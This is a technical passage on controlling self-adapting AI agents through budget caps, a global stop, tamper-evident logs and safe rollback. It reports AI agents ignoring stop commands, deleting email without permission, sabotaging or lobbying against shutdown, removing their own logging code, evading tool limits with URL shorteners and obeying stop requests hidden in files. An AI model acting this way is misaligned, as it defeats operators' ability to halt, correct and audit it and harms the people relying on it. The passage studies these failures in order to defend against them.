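Sub-agents should draw on the same budget as the agent that started them. If each of ten sub-agents had its own $3,000, the real cap would be $30,000. Vouchers and free replacements should also count toward the money cap, or the agent could keep giving money away in another form.

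### Reserving money before spending it

Suppose the shop has refunded $2,960 of its $3,000 cap. Two sub-agents check the total at the same moment, and each sees $40 left. Each sends a $40 refund, bringing the total to $3,040. With 20 sub-agents, the same mistake could put the total $760 over the cap.

The harness can prevent this by counting money as soon as it commits to a payment:

settled spending + in-flight spending ≤ cap

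In-flight spending is money the harness has reserved for actions that haven't finished. The harness handles reservations one at a time. The first sub-agent's request brings the total to $3,000, so the harness reserves the money and sends the refund. The second request would bring the total to $3,040, so the harness refuses it. When the payment provider confirms the first refund, the harness moves the $40 from in-flight to settled, and the total stays the same. If the refund fails, the harness releases the money. If the result is unclear, the reservation stays until someone finds out what happened.

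Some costs, such as the price of a long model reply, are unknown in advance. The harness can reserve the most the reply could cost and release the unspent amount afterwards.

An agent also needs enough budget left to finish properly. Ma and Wu give a formula for the number of further steps a system may start:

n = (B − H − e) / r, rounded down

The number of steps the system may still run is (B − H − e) / r, rounded down, where B is the cap, H is the amount used so far, e is the amount reserved for the final evaluation, and r is the amount one step needs. With a cap of 20 hours of computing, 16.2 already used, 0.2 reserved for the evaluation and 1 needed per step, the system may run three more steps. The formula works only if nothing else draws on the same budget without a reservation.

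### The refund cap on the bad day

On its bad day, the shop issued 200 refunds worth $8,000. If they were spread evenly over 24 hours, the agent was spending about $333 an hour. A $3,000 cap would have stopped the refunds after nine hours, when the agent had issued 75. Three-quarters of the refunds were not due, so the shop would have paid about 56 wrong ones instead of 150 and lost about $2,250 instead of $6,000.

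The cap would also have delayed valid refunds. About 19 of the 50 customers owed money would have received it before the cap tripped, and the rest would have had to wait for staff.

### Choosing a cap

A lower cap limits the loss but interrupts normal work on more days. The last column below assumes that each of the day's 1,000 tickets has an independent 5% chance of qualifying for a refund.

| Daily cap | Trips on the bad day after | Wrong refunds paid | Loss | Ordinary days interrupted |
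|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 7.2 hours | 45 | $1,800 | About 7% |
| $3,000 | 9 hours | About 56 | $2,250 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| $4,000 | 12 hours | 75 | $3,000 | Almost none |
| None | Never | 150 | $6,000 | None |

Of these, $3,000 looks best. Real demand is less regular, though, because one faulty batch of products could double the number of valid refunds, so the shop should look at its busiest ordinary days over the past year before choosing a cap. It shouldn't base the cap on a running average of the agent's own spending, since a bad version of the agent would then raise its cap by overspending.

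A second cap over a shorter period limits the loss much more. A good version issues about six refunds in three hours, while the bad one issues about 25. A limit of 15 refunds in each three-hour block would have tripped in under two hours on the bad day, after about 11 wrong refunds worth $450. It would interrupt a good version about twice a year if the average refund rate stayed constant throughout the day. A shop with busy evenings would need a higher limit during those hours.

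Neither cap catches a slow, steady loss. A version that issues 70 refunds a day, 20 of them not due, stays below $3,000 a day but costs the shop $800 a day. A monthly cap of $66,000, 10% above normal, would not trip until the 24th day. The daily check of five random refunds would have an 81% chance of finding a wrong one on the first day.

If a computing budget is too small, work may stop before it produces anything useful. Ma and Wu tried four caps on a simulated training task with a target score of 0.95. With a cap of 80 hours of computing, all 50 runs used the whole budget and none reached the target. With a cap of 160 hours, all 50 reached it, using 103 hours on average. Before setting a cap, an operator should measure how much computing the job normally takes to finish.

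### When the budget runs out

When the refund cap trips, the harness should refuse new refunds but let reserved ones finish. The agent can still answer questions about orders, and it passes refund tickets to staff. The harness also alerts a person, who checks a few of the day's refunds before deciding whether to raise the cap.

Warning a model that its budget is nearly gone is a poor substitute for enforcing the budget. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests to stop mid-task. One request said the model had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate immediately (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When the models had no way to verify where this request came from, they failed to stop in 20.6% of tests on one set of programming tasks and 31.1% on another. No other wording had a higher failure rate. In a separate run,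 the model Kimi K3 treated the warning as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

### A simulated test of budgets, stops and crashes

Ma and Wu built GuardrailLoop, a testbed for checking whether a self-improving system keeps to its budget, stops on command and recovers from crashes. It runs entirely in simulation. A controller plans the training of a shirt-folding robot, a table of fixed rules replaces the language model, and the budget is measured in simulated computing hours.

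A person sets the policy at the start, including the goal, the budget, the evaluation set and the release conditions. The software records a hash of this policy and checks it before every stage. To improve the training, the controller can only choose from a fixed catalogue of changes, and ordinary code sets the size of each one. Ma and Wu fed the system 176 test outputs, most of which contained an attempt to write to a protected setting, and it handled all of them correctly.

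Agents could still improve under these restrictions. All 50 runs reached the target score when catalogue changes were allowed after each training round, and none did without them. Ma and Wu had tuned the simulator so that the changes could succeed, so this result shows only that useful adaptation is possible under a fixed policy.

The software checked settled plus in-flight spending at every recorded step of 200 runs with different budgets and 40 runs that crashed and restarted with different computing resources. This total never exceeded the cap by more than a rounding error.

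To test the stop, Ma and Wu sent a stop command at three points in each of ten runs. Each of the 30 times, the run stopped without charging for another step and resumed only after an explicit command cleared the stop.

They also crashed the system at 24 points in each of ten runs. All 240 crashed runs ended with the same results and recorded spending as an uninterrupted run, but only 210 had a matching trace, the record of what the system did. In the other 30, the system crashed after calling its planner but before saving the answer, so it called the planner again.

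The repeated call was harmless because the rule table always gives the same answer. A language model might produce a different plan the second time, and a repeated refund would pay the customer twice. Ma and Wu explain why careful record-keeping alone can't solve this. If the harness crashes just after sending a refund, its records look the same as if it had crashed just before. Retrying may pay the customer twice, but not retrying may leave them unpaid. The payment provider has to either supply a conclusive record of what happened or accept a unique label on each request so that it can ignore repeats.

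The tests show only that the software follows its rules in one simulated task, and Ma and Wu warn against taking them to show that a real agent would be safe. For instance, a real power failure could wipe out computing that had been paid for but not yet recorded. Ma and Wu advise operators to cap money and energy independently. The shop could cap money by keeping only a few days' worth of refunds in the account the agent draws on.

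### A stop message that failed

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until told. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

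The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost the instruction to wait during this step. It then began running commands to delete email. A screenshot that Willison describes includes a command to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

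Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end the program there. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted.

These accounts don't establish why the messages failed. They may have reached the agent as ordinary chat, which it could read late or ignore. Shortly afterwards, a test release by OpenClaw (2026) made the software recognise more stop phrases in several languages, including "please stop". The release notes don't mention Yue's case. Handling these phrases in the harness is safer than leaving them to the model, but the harness still recognises a phrase only when it is the whole message, so "please stop deleting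 my email" would probably not work.

Yue needed a way to stop the agent without going through the conversation, such as using a phone to revoke its access through the email provider. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would also have limited the damage while nobody could reach the computer.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

An agent usually achieves more of its goal by continuing to run, so it may have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated agent that runs a car factory, where people will eventually press a button that ends the production of petrol cars. The agent earns 20 points per step by building ten petrol cars before the press, but at most 10 points per step by building electric cars afterwards. Before the press, it can also build nine petrol cars for 18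 points and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button later.

The agent lobbies against the button press because giving up 2 points is worthwhile if it preserves a step worth 20 points instead of 10. In Holtman's simulations where lobbying was most effective, people never pressed the button in the 25 steps simulated. Changing the reward can remove the incentive to lobby, but only if the rewards before and after the press balance exactly. If the reward for electric cars after the press is slightly too high, the agent lobbies for an earlier press.

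Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. Holtman lists five requirements for a corrigible agent with a shutdown button, from earlier work by Soares and colleagues:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey the button.
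- Otherwise, it does its normal work.

Holtman built a safety layer that recalculates the balance of rewards when someone presses the button, and proved that it meets all five requirements in a mathematical model. The proof doesn't cover environments hostile enough to break the layer. Holtman later found a case where an agent met every requirement but was still less corrigible than people would want. The method adjusts an explicit reward function, which an agent built on a language model and a folder of notes doesn't have.

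*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarises related results. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a reinforcement learning agent that is repeatedly interrupted can learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that only some training algorithms can be made safe in this respect. Thornley proved that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other goals. Benavoli and colleagues showed that no finite penalty can rule out disobeying a stop in every case, so obeying it has to rank above every other goal.

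The result on repeated interruptions matters most for the shop, whose agent learns from its own record. Suppose staff stop the agent whenever refunds rise quickly, and the nightly update treats the interrupted tickets as failures. The agent might then write itself a note to spread refunds through the day, which would keep the next collapse from triggering the three-hour cap. The harness should leave interrupted tickets out of the update, so that a stop counts as neither success nor failure.

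### Whether current models stop when told

Most models usually stop when asked. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models from 2026 by inserting stop requests into 150 recorded programming tasks and sessions, using six wordings and ten positions in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. The worst model failed in 11.7% of tests on one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% on each of the three sets.

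Some models kept working even after the signature check confirmed the request. They often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished.

In earlier tests without signatures, every model complied less often on at least one set of tasks. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests without signatures and in none when it could check them. In 77% of the failures without signatures, the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that looks for refusals would therefore miss most of these failures.

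Models can also stop when they shouldn't. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and data that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. A customer could try the same by putting a stop request in a ticket.

Researchers disagree about how worrying the older evidence is. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the standing instructions instead of the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets the same experiments more sceptically, because most of the 13 models showed little sign of widespread resistance. Explicitly telling the models in the user's message to allow shutdown also cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72%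 for Grok 4.

The sceptical reading seems to describe typical models more fairly, but even a low rate of ignoring stop messages matters when many copies run at once. If 40 copies were each working on a ticket, and each independently had a 1.4% chance of ignoring a stop message, the chance that at least one carried on would be 43%. Biyani and colleagues also tested models only on programming, and the models had no chance to prevent a stop request from being sent.

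### Building the global stop

Perez concludes that a stop has to depend on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. The harness carries out every action, so a person can halt the agent there even if the model doesn't stop when told to.

One switch is rarely enough, however. Perez lists six places to halt an agent, and the shop could realistically use four of them.

| Where to halt | What stops | What may continue |
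|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Tool calls already sent |
| Connections to tools | Use of those tools | Attempts through another tool or route |
| The server that runs the harness | That copy of the agent | A copy started elsewhere |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Effects on other systems, possibly with damaged logs |

The shop's global stop should therefore run as a small separate service, on its own server and with credentials the agent can't read. One command would start this sequence:

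1. The harness refuses every new tool call. It also refuses if it can't reach the stop service.
2. The service revokes the agent's credentials with the payment provider, the order system and the email provider. This disables even copies that nobody knew were running.
3. It ends all running tickets and sub-agents, freezes the queues and disables scheduled jobs, including the nightly memory update. It also locks any storage that several copies can write to.
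4. It uses a separate read-only credential to look up every reserved refund and marks each one as paid, unpaid or unclear. Nothing retries, and staff settle the unclear cases.
5. It saves the memory, the queues and the logs, passes open tickets to staff and sends waiting customers a prepared message.
6. It confirms that no copy is running, that a test call with the old credentials fails, and that no new refunds appear in the payment provider's records.

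The order matters because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators must shut equipment down in a set sequence to avoid causing the accident they are trying to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state, so the operator must define it. For the shop, a safe state means that no money can move, no customer waits without an answer, and staff know the status of every refund. It doesn't include recovering refunds already paid, which is a separate task.

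The stop should also work if someone cuts the connection to it. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that run only while an outside party keeps renewing their authorisation. The shop can do this in software by giving the harness a permit that expires after five minutes unless the stop service renews it. However, a fault in the stop service will then also halt an agent that is working properly.

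Any member of the shop's staff should be able to stop the agent, because a needless stop means a few hours of extra work, while a late one could cost thousands of dollars. The service must still check that the stop command comes from staff. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

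People also have to know that they are allowed to use the stop. In February 2026, for more than 20 minutes, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The operator then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The shop could help its staff by naming clear triggers for using the stop in advance, such as two wrong refunds in the daily sample.

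After a global stop, the agent must stay off until a person restarts it. Many servers automatically restart a program that has ended unexpectedly, so the stop has to remain in effect after a program restart or a reboot. Before restarting the agent, a manager should know what went wrong, choose a version that passes the current release tests, and issue new credentials. The manager should also review the frozen queues, since they may still contain the refunds that caused the stop.

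An agent can be restarted gradually. In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. It restored access in stages, and reopened Fable 5 worldwide only after training a classifier to block the known way around the model's safeguards. The shop could first let the agent answer order questions, then let it issue refunds on 5% of tickets under a lower cap.

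## Keeping a complete log

Before restarting the agent after a global stop, a manager has to know what the agent did and which version of it was running. The manager can rely on the log for this only if it is detailed enough, nobody has edited it and no events are missing.

### What a record contains

A reader should be able to reconstruct an action from the log without asking the agent about it. In the shop, the record of one refund might look like this:

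| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | Entry 48,213, 14:02:07, ticket 7731 |
| Agent version | Model release, hashes of the memory file, tools and refund policy |
| Input | Customer's message and order 50992, stored separately under their hashes |
| Memory in the prompt | Notes 12 and 31 |
| Authority | Standing rule for refunds up to $40, set by the support manager |
| Approval | None needed, because the policy program confirmed the refund was due |
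| Exact call | Refund $40 on order 50992, label R-7731-1 |
| Provider's answer | Refund succeeded, with the provider's reference number, 14:02:09 |
| Cost | $40 refunded, $0.06 of model use |

The model's name alone doesn't identify the agent's version, because the agent rewrites its memory every night. Ding and colleagues argue that outside effects must stay traceable to the stored state that authorised them. On the shop's bad day, staff could list every refund the agent issued while the note about refunding promptly was in its prompt. The list wouldn't prove that the note caused each refund, but staff would know where to look first. Each nightly update also needs a record of the old and new hashes, the tickets it drew on and the release gate's decision.

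The log should record the full chain of delegated authority behind each action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a person delegating to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation systems usually keep only one link of this chain, typically the latest caller. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and human oversight. When a person approves a refund, the shop should therefore record who approved it, what the screen displayed and how long the decision took.

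The log entry for each call should include the request's final destination as well as the address the agent requested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL shorteners, services that redirect a short web address to a longer one, to get around limits in its fetch tool. A log with only the short address would not show the real destination.

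The harness can also save the model's written reasoning, but that is an incomplete record of why the model acted.

### Writing the record before and after the action

The harness should write the log because it can record exactly which calls it sent, whereas agents often misreport their own work. The agent must not be able to edit the logging code, since one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the code that recorded its tool calls.

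If the harness logged a refund only after the payment provider answered, a crash in between could leave a payment with no trace in the log. It is safer to write two entries:

1. The harness writes the intended call, with a unique label, and waits for the log to confirm that it has saved the entry.
2. It sends the call to the payment provider with the same label.
3. It adds the provider's answer as a new entry under that label, leaving the first entry unchanged.

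If step 1 fails, the harness doesn't send the refund. If the harness crashes later, the log contains an intended refund with no result, and staff can use the label to look up the refund with the provider. An alert should go to a person if an intended refund still has no result after a few minutes.

A harness's log may also be wrong if the harness is faulty or compromised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain, a common protection against editing, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In the shop, the proxy that holds the payment credential could write this second log, since every refund must pass through it.

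### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it, so that a later edit breaks the link. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, each entry has a sequence number n, some content cₙ and a hash hₙ:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, cₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing hashes. The chain works as follows:

1. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous hash.
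2. For each new entry, the program combines the previous hash, the sequence number and the content, and computes the new hash. It always writes the content in the same format, because even a change in the order of the fields would produce a different hash.
3. To check the log, a verifier starts at the beginning, recomputes every hash and compares it with the saved one.

If someone changes a refund in entry 2 from $400 to $40, the entry's content no longer matches its hash. If they also recompute that hash, it no longer matches the "previous hash" saved in entry 3. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch, so an investigator knows where to start.

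But someone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves a valid chain. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain. To detect either, the operator needs to keep copies of the latest hash and its sequence number where the attacker can't change them.

| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
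| Changing one entry | Detected | Detected |
| Deleting an entry from the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Swapping two entries | Detected | Detected |
| Deleting the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the copy is newer than the deleted entries |
| Rewriting an entry and every later hash | Missed | Detected if the copy is newer than the rewritten entry |
| Never logging an action | Missed | Missed |

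A digital signature is another defence. The logging service signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who can edit the log can't forge a replacement entry without the secret key, but whoever controls the key can. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers of any log an operator runs entirely on its own systems still have to trust the operator.

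The outside copy can go to storage that refuses changes for a fixed period, to a public log that accepts only additions, or to a service that issues trusted timestamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. A simpler option for the shop is to send the latest hash every hour to locked storage with another company, under an account that neither the agent nor its engineers can administer. An attacker could then rewrite at most the last hour of the log undetected, which on the bad day would have covered about eight refunds.

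### Testing whether anything is missing

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every action the agent took has an entry. The last row of the table shows why integrity doesn't prove completeness, although operators often assume it does. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal because its recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that inspecting a log cannot rule out an unlogged violation by comparing two situations. In one, the agent made only the refunds in the log. In the other, it also made a forbidden refund that nobody logged. The entries, signatures and outside copies are identical in both, so an auditor cannot use them to tell which situation occurred. A single authentic entry can prove that the agent broke a rule if there is also a full record of what it was allowed to do. Showing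 that it never broke a rule requires independent records that would contain any violation.

**Outside records provide a check on the log.** Every day, a program can use its own read-only credential to download the payment provider's list of refunds and match it to the log by label. If a refund appears only in the provider's list, the log is incomplete. If the log shows a successful refund that the provider doesn't list, the entry may be fabricated. The shop can do the same with the email provider's list of sent messages and the cloud provider's list of servers started and files deleted. The model provider's bill could also reveal an unknown copy of the agent, because the copy would still use the model. Some actions leave no outside record, such as reading a customer's file in a database that doesn't log access.

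An engineer can test the log by sending test refunds by every route the agent might use and checking that each one appears in it. If 59 randomly chosen test events all appear, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such events go missing. At least one test should bypass the harness by using the agent's payment credential directly. The harness's log won't contain that refund, so the daily reconciliation should flag it.

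Comparing the log with the ticket system can reveal missing sessions, because the system numbers tickets independently of the agent. If it sent the agent 1,000 tickets and the log contains 988 sessions, somebody has to find the other 12 before drawing conclusions from the log.

None of these tests would have found a problem on the shop's bad day, because the harness could have logged all 200 refunds perfectly.

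### A review that missed some sessions

A large review can still be incomplete. Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation sessions found only three of the four known break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from sessions that also had internet access.

Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The missing transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January, so reading the original 141,006 sessions more carefully would not have found it.

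Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the search, much like finding planted events, but four is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The result also covers only serious incidents. In October, Anthropic reported less severe actions from evaluations and internal use, including a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

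Raftari concludes from the missed case that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". An operator who reports a clean review should therefore also report how many sessions took place, how many the review covered, and how many planted events it found.

### Activity hidden inside a sandbox

Isolation can create gaps in the log. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors their computers for suspicious activity. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. In response, Anthropic lets administrators download event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

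The shop has a similar problem with its temporary containers, because a log kept inside one disappears when the ticket closes. The harness can log every tool call that leaves the container, but not necessarily the commands the agent runs inside it. The container should therefore send its events to the logging service as they happen, over a connection that lets it add entries but not read or change them. Code in the container could still send false events, so the shop should trust the container's entries less than the harness's.

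Anthropic points out that if a malicious tool result tricks an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. If the log also includes what the agent read before each call, investigators may be able to find the cause. Logging doesn't prevent the leak, so Anthropic also inspects tool results before the model receives them.

### Private data and storage

A detailed log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so it is a target for attackers. It should never contain passwords or payment keys, only the identifier of the credential the harness used. Few people should be able to read the full text.

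Customers may also have a right to have their data erased, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can edit. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the private text and stores it separately from the part the chain protects, which contains a hash of the text and the decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The remaining entries still verify, and a reader can still see what the agent decided.

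The hash can leak information if the text is easy to guess. Someone could hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match. The logging service can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and erasing that value along with the text.

Storage is a smaller problem for the shop. If each ticket takes ten model calls and each call involves 50 kilobytes of text, 1,000 tickets a day produce 500 megabytes daily, or about 90 gigabytes in six months. Much of that is the same policy and memory repeated in every prompt, which the shop can save once and refer to by hash.

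### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some used in areas such as hiring and biometric identification, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, which is especially relevant to an agent that modifies itself. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a completeness test, so an operator could comply with it and still have a log with gaps.

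The duty doesn't apply yet. Many guides still give August 2, 2026 as the start date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. The operator of a self-adapting agent shouldn't rely on that exception, because the agent's updates might add up to a significant design change.

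Once the duty applies, suppliers of high-risk systems must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act. Companies that use these systems have the same minimum, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but six months is still a sensible minimum because some complaints and payment disputes arrive long after the refund.

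### Making sure someone reads it

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. A fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Detection also has to lead to action. Raftari recounts that OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents scanning for open network ports on June 27, 2026, but the evaluation continued. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face about two weeks later.

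The shop can't read 1,000 sessions a day, so a program should check every entry and alert a named person to a broken chain, a refund missing from the log, an intended action with no result, or a missing session. Staff who check the daily sample of five refunds should also open the full log for each, because they may notice a problem that no alert covers. The shop can test the alerts by occasionally withholding a planted refund from a copy of the log and timing the response.

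## Why restoring the agent does not undo what it did, and how to recover

With a complete log, staff can find out what a faulty agent did, but undoing it is a separate problem. Rolling back the agent takes seconds because the harness only has to replace some files with saved copies. This doesn't reverse the payments or recall the messages that the shop has already sent.

### What rollback changes

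Zhai and colleagues write an agent's state at time t as a pair (Eₜ, Wₜ), where Eₜ is its internal state, such as the conversation so far, and Wₜ is the state of the world it acts on. For a self-adapting agent, Eₜ also includes its memory, tools, workflow and weights. Wₜ includes the payments the agent has made, the messages people have read, the data it has disclosed and any decisions other people have made as a result.

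Suppose an agent in state (E₀, W₀) issues a refund and moves to (E₁, W₁). If the operator then restores the earlier checkpoint, the change is:

(E₁, W₁) → (E₀, W₁)

Restoring the agent creates a combination that had never existed, rather than the (E₀, W₀) the operator may have hoped to return to. The agent's records date from before the refund, but the customer already has the money.

An operator can also restore the part of W that they control, such as the files in a sandbox. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and context together at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it can go back to an earlier step with a note about what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed its parts one at a time.

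| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| It went back, with context and files restored and a note kept | 87.8% |
| The same, without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| The same, without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| The same, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not going back at all, because the changes from the abandoned attempt stayed in place. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. An agent that pays refunds through an outside provider therefore has much the same problem, because the refunds remain paid after it is restored, however good its checkpoints are.

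Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the "output commit" problem, citing work by Strom and Yemini from 1985 and a survey by Elnozahy and colleagues from 2002. A program can return to a checkpoint after a crash, but it can't take back output it has already released, such as cash from a cash machine. Before releasing output, it must therefore save enough information to rebuild the state that produced it. After a crash, the program uses those records to return to that state, so it never resumes from a point before the output.

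Restoring a checkpoint works after a crash because the operator wants to recreate the same history. After a bad memory update, the operator wants a different history, but restoring the agent doesn't reverse the refunds it has already paid. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help with that, so the operator has to take separate action to compensate for those refunds.

### How a restored agent acts twice

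Rollback can also add to the damage. A restored agent has no internal record of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent makes up a new reference number, and the bank has no record of that number, so it sends Bob another $500.

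In a test with a simulated bank, Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This shows the failure is easy to produce but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks. For each one, they found user reports or documentation of related problems, such as tools that run again when a session resumes. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

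Ordinary software is less prone to this because it usually sends an identical request when it retries. A language model may write a slightly different request, even at settings meant to remove randomness, because hardware rounding errors can change its output.

A restore can also bring back used permissions. In another scenario, an employee gets a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, and the agent uses it. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the approval again, with no record of having used it, and the employee tells the agent to use it on a different customer. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. The shop's harness should likewise record used approvals somewhere a restore can't change.

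### One key per intended action

An idempotency key is an identifier that a caller attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. If the service has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of carrying out the request again. The bank in the example checked for repeated reference numbers, but the check failed because the model generated a new number after the restore.

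*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such keys help when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Although nobody has restored the agent in this case, it likewise can't tell whether its action took effect. The same uncertainty caused the repeated planner calls in Ma and Wu's crash tests. Across 12 simulated workplace tasks, two small Llama models that simply retried produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, produced one in 58.4%, so using a better model doesn't solve the problem.

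Only three of the 12 services recognised keys, so adding them to the requests had a limited benefit. In trials where the newer models could do the task when there was no fault, they recovered 33.2% of the time with keys and 21.5% without. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid replies by the models. Operators should therefore test whether a service recognises keys, and for how long, before relying on them. Sah and colleagues did not test whether the services would still recognise a key after a restart.

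Sah and colleagues computed the key from the task, the tool and the arguments, so an identical request gets the same key even after the harness restarts. But if the model changes one argument slightly, the key changes. Two legitimate payments of the same amount within one task would look like a repeat.

The shop can avoid both problems by letting the harness assign the key. Each refund already has a label in the log, such as R-7731-1 for the first refund on ticket 7731. The label has to identify the intended refund, because if the harness numbered attempts instead, a replay would be labeled R-7731-2 and the customer would receive a second payment.

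### A record outside the checkpoint

Keys only help with services that support them, so the harness also needs its own record of what the agent has done. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the checkpoint. After a restore, their system, ACRFence, would compare each new call with that log:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without acting again.
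- If it differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
- If it relies on a used credential, the system informs the agent before the call goes out.

A language model would make the comparison, because it can ignore unimportant differences such as a new timestamp. Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be fooled by an attack. A refund has only a few important fields, so ordinary code can compare the order, item, amount and recipient more safely.

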